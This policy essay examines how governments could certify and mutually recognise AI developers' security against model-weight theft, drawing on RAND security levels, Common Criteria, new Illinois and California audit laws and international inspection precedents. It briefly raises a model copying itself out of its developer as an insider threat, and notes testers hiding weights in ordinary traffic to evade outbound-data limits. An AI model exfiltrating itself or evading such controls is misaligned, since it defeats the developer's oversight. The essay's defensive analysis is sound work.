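RAND's scale grades the attacker a company should withstand, so it is closer to the Common Criteria's vulnerability analysis levels (AVA_VAN) than to its Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs). The EALs look similar but grade the depth of the examination.

A useful certificate would have to state both which attackers a developer's security can withstand and how thoroughly that was examined. RAND's scale has no separate grade for the examination, so two developers could both claim SL3, one after filling in a checklist and the other after outside experts had spent six months trying to steal its weights. At SL3, RAND does say a company should hire an elite outside team to test its security, with access to its designs and code. But this testing is part of the company's own defence, and RAND did not specify what an independent auditor would have to do before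 confirming the level.

The threshold for failure is also less clear than in a smart-card evaluation. A card fails at AVA_VAN.5 if the evaluators find an attack that scores below a fixed number of points. RAND defines an SL4 system as one that "can likely thwart most standard operations" by leading institutions. If a test team stole the weights in one attempt out of ten, an auditor could not tell from that definition whether the company had failed.

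Even a good system may not hold out against repeated attacks. If each operation had a 5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 20 would succeed is 64%. The attackers RAND considers at SL4 can mount more than 100 such operations a year, though not all against one company.

### What auditors check now

Developers first set their own security rules, in policies that link stronger models to stronger protection. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some have committed to protecting their weights from cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which roughly corresponds to SL3. Others have made no public commitment on security.

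Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a broader move from disclosure to independent verification. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, developers of the largest models must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 if their annual revenue is above $500 million. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. However, the developer pays the auditor and presumably chooses it, as vendors do with evaluation laboratories.

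The developer also writes much of what the auditor checks. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that each company publishes a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and audits check that the company follows its own standards. The framework resembles a security target without a protection profile. A company that promised to withstand only amateurs might therefore pass its audit, while a more secure company fails for falling slightly short of a promise to withstand intelligence services.

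The auditor's report doesn't lead to a certificate either. A developer must keep the full report, but it publishes only a redacted copy and sends the same copy to Illinois. In Sweden, the certification body reads the laboratory's findings before deciding whether a firewall passes. The law firm Akerman compares SB 315 to securities law because it requires disclosure and leaves the public to judge. Illinois can still fine developers for violations, including breaking their own frameworks, up to $1 million for the first and up to $3 million for later ones.

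Under the Illinois law, the state can recognize compliance with federal rules in place of its own if the federal rules are at least as strict and also require independent audits. Morrison Foerster describes this option only for federal rules, not for audits under foreign law.

In July, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) noted that neither California nor New York required independent audits. On 9 September California's governor signed two laws on outside assessment, CIO Dive reported. SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. According to a CalMatters summary written before the bill became law, the agency in charge can investigate auditors and remove them from the register. These powers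 give California some control over misconduct, but an honest auditor may still not know how to test a data centre's defences.

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI are asked to state which attackers their security should withstand. In August 2026, Euractiv reported that the EU had asked AI developers to detail their security practices. The answers could show officials how much those practices differ between companies, although asking a company to describe its defences isn't the same as inspecting them.

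Six technology companies also signed an accord at the White House on 29 September. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a foreign government could not count on the audits continuing.

### Theft in laws about model safety

Most of these rules cover both model safety, which concerns what a model might do or help somebody do, and security against theft, which concerns who can get hold of it. A developer could do well on one and badly on the other. Auditors test safety largely by studying how the model behaves, but to test security they have to look at buildings, networks and staff.

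Illinois covers safety and security in one framework. Protecting unreleased weights is only one of the eight topics Morrison Foerster lists, and the auditor must show competence in frontier model safety, which need not include experience with burglary or espionage. A foreign government could therefore learn very little about a developer's security from an overall finding of "substantial compliance".

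The law's reporting duty reflects the same priorities, because theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model and quietly used it for research, the developer would probably not have to report the theft under that rule.

The subjects overlap when the model itself might try to copy itself out of the company. Thiergart and colleagues treat such a model as a kind of insider threat, and expect many of the defences against insiders to work against it too. A security certificate could cover those defences without judging whether the model is likely to try.

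### Which parts of a certificate exist

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven American security regimes in fields such as nuclear power and health care. It finds that an effective regime needs a capable institution, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. The table applies these four criteria to AI developers and adds a fifth, the scope of the audit.

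| Element | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | RAND's list of five settings | A rule that the certificate must cover every copy of the weights, including those at cloud companies |
| Criteria | RAND's controls for SL3, a first draft for SL5 | A version that several governments have adopted, and a detailed standard for SL4 |
| Test methods | Penetration tests, FIPS 140 validation for encryption, European site requirements for smart cards | An agreed way to decide whether a whole company has reached a level |
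| Auditors | Independence rules in Illinois, a register in California | Accreditation for testing a developer's security against theft |
| State body | Offices that write guidance or receive redacted reports | An authority that supervises auditors, checks their full reports and answers for the certificates |
| Enforcement | Fines in Illinois | Power to withdraw a certificate and a duty to warn other governments |

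The criteria are the most developed part. Governments could probably adopt SL3 first, since experts mostly agree on it and RAND has broken it down into controls that an auditor can check. But SL3 addresses attacks by criminals and insiders, and many governments are more worried about attacks by other states.

The lack of a responsible authority is a bigger obstacle to recognition than the lack of a finished standard. The SL5 draft makes the company's own chief security officer, or a site security manager, the accreditation authority for its buildings. This may work inside a company, but a foreign government would have no official to question and no certification body to assess.

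Even with such an authority, attacks by the developer's own government would be difficult to cover. A certificate from that government would be poor evidence that the weights were safe from it. RAND's analysis mostly assumes that the spies are foreign, and it warns that companies will find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic targets.

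## How each approach would work for AI developers

Suppose the United States sets up an authority to certify AI developers' security, and the authority certifies a Californian developer at SL4, the level meant to withstand most ordinary operations by leading intelligence services. Japan has to decide whether to rely on that certification, although the developer's security plans are secret and no Japanese official has seen its data centres.

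Japan would rely on a firewall's certificate when buying the firewall. It might use an AI developer's certificate to decide whether ministries may send the company confidential data, or how urgently to prepare for a hostile state running a stolen copy of the model. If the developer's security is worse than certified, Japan will get both decisions wrong.

### Aviation, finance and nuclear precedents

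Researchers have proposed several international arrangements for AI, but most borrow from fields other than product certification. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether a country had put agreed rules into law and could enforce them. In one version, each country would license AI developers, large training runs and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. Regulators could require measures against unauthorised copying of model weights. The IAIO could tell Japan that the American regulator was competent, but not whether the Californian developer had reached SL4.

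The model comes mainly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how governments oversee their airlines and publishes the results. If a country falls short, the US aviation regulator can bar its airlines. The International Maritime Organization does similar audits for shipping. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, also checks whether a country's rules work in practice. Under the IAIO, members could ban imports that incorporate AI from uncertified countries and stop selling those countries chips. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter post by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major players could start the system and use trade to draw in the rest.

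China accepts foreign certificates more readily in aviation than in IT security. Trager and colleagues quote a Chinese law that recognises foreign airworthiness certificates and crew licences if the issuing country's requirements meet ICAO's minimum. China therefore doesn't object to foreign certificates in general. The reason for the difference may be that a government might gain from certifying a firewall it can break into, but not from certifying an unsafe aircraft.

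Other proposals are modelled on nuclear inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that would set standards for AI, audit compliance and perhaps eventually send auditors into data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty based on nuclear and arms-control agreements. The United States and China would lead a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and inspectors would have continuing physical access to AI chips. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building a superintelligence, so it focuses on what developers train rather than on how well they guard it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that such draft agreements rely largely on controlling hardware.

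*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) also draws lessons for AI from five security agreements, including the IAEA. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre, expects an AI treaty to need a hybrid of existing inspection systems.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) is closer to product certification. It recommends one certificate for a company's management system and another for its products, both based on the same standard. It would also extend the international networks of accreditation bodies to AI, so that countries could recognise each other's results. Trager and colleagues mention a similar system for electrical goods, in which certification bodies review each other and countries may not repeat tests. That system is very close to the CCRA, but they chose the aviation model for the IAIO.

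### The American certificate in Japan

The table applies the four approaches to the American certificate. Trager and colleagues make two of the points, that allies would share more with each other and that an international inspectorate could leak secrets. The rest is extrapolation from firewalls, smart cards and encryption modules.

| Approach | What Japan would learn | What the United States would reveal | What could go wrong |
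|---|---|---|---|
| Common minimum | The developer meets a basic standard | A public summary, and a few case files for peer assessors | Japan treats a basic certificate as proof against spies |
| Small group | Which attacks the testers tried and how far they got | Detailed audit reports, to a few allies | An ally leaks the findings, or all members overlook the same attack |
| Joint body | Whatever its own officials see during the audit | Almost everything the auditors need | Secrets leak, or the larger partner controls the standard |
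| No recognition | Only what it can find out for itself | Nothing, unless the developer accepts a Japanese inspection | Japan misjudges the risk, or many countries demand their own inspections |

### A common minimum

If a large group of states followed the CCRA, they would recognise only what auditors in every member country could reproduce. They might settle on SL3. Japan would then have to accept the American certificate as evidence that the developer could resist criminals and insiders, but not as evidence that it could resist foreign intelligence services.

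A minimum could still prevent thefts, because a thief can choose the easiest target. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a state that is careful with its own AI systems may still face the same hazards from other countries' systems. Few countries have leading developers, but many more have data centres where a foreign developer might rent machines. If the Californian company keeps a copy of its weights in Ireland, a basic standard that Ireland enforces may protect the weights better than an SL4 standard that applies only in California.

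The IAIO would also set a common minimum, but for regulators. It could give Japan a published verdict on whether another country's supervision works, which the CCRA doesn't offer. However, a thief needs only one insecure developer, and even a competent regulator can have one under its supervision.

### A small group

Suppose instead that the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom and France follow the SOG-IS model. Each country would have to show that its experts can attack a well-defended data centre before the others recognise its SL4 certificates. Members would also exchange full audit reports, as four European certification bodies do for chip factories. Japan would see, for example, that the testers spent four months on the Californian developer and reached its office network but not its model weights.

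Trager and colleagues expect aligned countries to share information more willingly, and to trust each other's judgement where they can't share it. They also think fewer members could reach agreement faster. But countries outside the group would have less reason to accept its standards. A basic standard for everyone could coexist with a stricter one for the group.

Japan might not qualify at first, just as most SOG-IS members never qualified for smart cards. The only qualified authority for AI might be American, in which case the other members would be trusting the United States much as they would without the group.

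Allies can also be competitors. An American developer may fear that its methods will reach Japanese AI companies through the audit reports. Auditors can reduce this risk by leaving most of those methods out. A report on whether a thief could copy a model's weights has to describe locks, networks and access rights, but it doesn't have to explain how the company trained the model.

### A joint body

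The United States and Japan could also run a joint programme, as the United States and Canada do for encryption. Japanese officials would help supervise the audit and read the full results, so Japan wouldn't have to judge an American authority from outside. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, argued for outside inspectors by comparing them to a company that inspects lifts. He said that a sign saying the building's owner had checked the lift might not be as credible as one from the company.

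A joint body might be able to manage the work. According to the Alva Myrdal Centre, the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Far fewer AI sites would need protection against intelligence services, so a joint body could spend months at each one with a much smaller staff than the IAEA's.

Trager and colleagues nevertheless advise against having an international body inspect the most advanced companies. They think inspections would probably spread technical secrets, either because the body's staff learned them or because someone stole its files. They would instead leave these companies to their home governments, though the IAIO could inspect firms in countries that asked for help. This protects the secrets, but Japan would again have to rely on the American authority's word about the most advanced companies.

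A larger partner could also shape the standard to suit itself, as the NSA may have done with the encryption method Dual_EC_DRBG. If the NSA knew of a weakness in widely used data-centre equipment and wanted to exploit it abroad, it might prefer that the joint programme not test for it.

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted gives the United States and China equal power by letting each veto the technical body's decisions. If a certification programme had the same rule, either government could protect its own developer from a bad result.

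### No recognition, and the talks between the United States and China

If Japan ignores the American certificate and wants to repeat the evaluation, it would have to ask the developer to admit Japanese inspectors, perhaps as a condition for selling AI services in Japan. China can make a foreign company send its firewall to a Chinese laboratory, but a data centre can't be moved. The developer might refuse to admit the inspectors, as Symantec did when it stopped using some laboratories in Russia, or the US government might forbid the visit.

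Repeating a firewall evaluation mostly wastes money, but repeatedly inspecting an AI developer could make its model weights easier to steal. If 20 governments each sent a team, many more people would know how the company protects its weights. Security could therefore be worse if governments refused to recognise each other's certificates and each insisted on its own inspection.

The current AI talks between the United States and China don't seem to be heading towards a recognition agreement. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. The next exchange was due by November (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release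 (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings between the two countries, but he did not list certifying developers' security as an aim.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks, while Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. The details of the incident channel were still unsettled. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported.

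Governments could still use the channel to warn each other quickly, which is one of the things recognition agreements have done badly. If criminals stole a model from the Californian developer, the United States could tell China without describing the company's defences, but it would be very unlikely to do so if it suspected China of the theft.

Arms control is a poor precedent for certifying security against theft, even if it suits limits on training. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, Soviet inspectors worked at a plant in Utah, and Americans at one in the Soviet Union, to check what the other side was making. A Chinese team auditing an American developer at SL4 would instead be studying the defences meant to keep China out.

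### Where AI developers differ from products

A Japanese ministry that doubts a firewall's certificate can avoid the risk by not buying the firewall. Rejecting a Californian AI developer's weak security certificate would stop Japan from relying on it but wouldn't prevent the theft of the developer's model. A thief could then use the model to attack Japanese hospitals, even if Japan had never bought anything from the company. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* makes this point more generally about hazards that cross borders.

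One reply is that Japan faces this danger with or without an agreement. A certificate is useful if Japan learns more from it than it could find out otherwise, and at present Japan knows very little about foreign developers' security. The trade measures in the IAIO proposal would also let members put pressure on a careless country, but this would work better against small countries than large ones. The United States can bar a small country's airlines with little harm to itself, but refusing American AI would do Japan serious harm.

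An honest audit of an AI developer can also help a thief steal its model weights. When an evaluator finds a flaw in a firewall, the vendor can send every customer a fix. A report on a data centre, however, might show that one entrance has no working alarm, or that four administrators can each copy the weights without approval. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that inspectors with access to a developer's code would pose security risks. Scher and colleagues also list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their treaty.

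Trager and colleagues suggest learning from how the IAEA handles reports from national intelligence services. The agency limits access to a few employees, has staff sign non-disclosure agreements and punishes breaches. They expect such measures to help without fully solving the problem. The American authority could also wait until the developer had repaired a weakness before telling Japan about it. That would work for a missing alarm, which the company could fix in a week. If the weakness were in the design of the chips, Japan might wait years for the report, or receive it while a thief could still exploit the weakness.

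The American authority might also be too lenient. Trager and colleagues warn of a race to the bottom in which countries weaken their rules to compete, as they might also do in product certification. With AI, refusing a single certificate could hurt one of the country's most important companies and reveal to foreign spies that the company's defences were weak.

But the United States has a much stronger interest in protecting the Californian developer's weights than in the quality of a firewall that a foreign ministry will use. If another state stole the weights, the United States could lose part of its lead in AI. Its authority would have good reason to make the company fix a weakness, but less reason to admit to Japan that the weakness existed. Japan should probably worry more about the authority issuing the certificate before the company has fixed its weaknesses than about the authority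 ignoring them. Foreign assessors could check for this by comparing when weaknesses were found and fixed with when certificates were issued.

There are very few AI developers to assess. This removes one weakness of peer assessment, because foreign experts could examine every case instead of a small sample. But they would have little to compare. If the American authority had certified five developers and the British authority one, the experts could infer almost nothing from differences in the results about which authority was stricter.

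The authorities' records would not help much either. Suppose each of five certified developers has a 10% chance of having its weights stolen in any year, and that the risks are independent. The chance of no thefts in two years is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Developers with poor security could therefore easily have a clean record, and an unnoticed theft would not appear in it.

Staged thefts would give the members better evidence. A developer could put a file of random numbers, as large as its real weights, behind the same defences, and a team from another member country could try to copy it. The members would learn how far the team got, and no real model would be put at risk. They could repeat the exercise at each developer with the same time limit and budget, which would allow some comparison even among five companies. Each developer would have to let a foreign team attack its systems, so the exercise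 probably suits only close allies.

### Where the comparison is more useful

Recognition worked best for smart cards, partly because a card is a small object that a laboratory can attack in isolation. Governments may be able to certify a similar object for AI. *AI Security Priorities* discusses special hardware that would hold model weights and control their use. It suggests this hardware could support international agreements, because other countries could verify a developer's commitments about its models.

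If the Californian developer used these modules, a Japanese laboratory could buy one and try to extract its contents. It wouldn't need to visit California, and its report would reveal nothing about the company's guards or administrators. The laboratories could score attacks as they do for bank cards. Testing the hardware can't show whether the company kept all its weights in the modules, so Japan would also have to check that.

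Suitable hardware may take time to arrive. Many AI chips already offer a trusted execution environment, a protected area that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. *AI Security Priorities* also accepts that hardware custody would not be a complete solution. For example, the weights have to exist somewhere during training, before the developer can load the finished model into a module.

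A data-centre building is another fairly narrow thing to certify. If the Irish data centre had its own certificate, several developers that rented machines there could reuse it, just as card makers share a certified factory. Auditors could check the building's walls, guards and outgoing connections without learning any developer's training methods. They would still have to examine how administrators in California controlled the machines in Ireland, because a thief who took over an administrator's account might not need to enter the building.

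The members could also share knowledge about attacks without sharing audit reports. Suppose British testers find they can get around a limit on outgoing data by hiding model weights in ordinary customer traffic. They could add the method to a confidential catalogue without naming the developer, and Japanese and American auditors would then test for it at other companies.

Intelligence services might leave their best methods out of the catalogue so they could keep using them. A country could instead recommend a defence without explaining the attack it guards against, an option that Trager and colleagues discuss for the IAIO's standards. They concede that other countries may be less willing to act on advice given without reasons. A small group with a long record of cooperation would probably find this easier than a large one.

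A developer's certificate would also need to expire quickly. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021), in *AI Certification*, recommend emphasising governance rules that stay useful for a long time and updating technical requirements as AI changes. The American authority could follow this advice by issuing a certificate lasting several years for how the company approves new sites and staff, and a 12-month certificate for its technical defences. The technical certificate could also lapse as soon as the company moved its weights to an unaudited data centre.

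If certificates were short and every audit started from nothing, companies would spend much of their time being audited. A six-month audit would leave a company only half a year before it had to prepare for the next one. The authority could keep a small team at the company to check changes as they happened, but staff who spent years there might become too friendly with the people they audited. Rotating the team would reduce that risk, but more people would then know how the company protected its weights.
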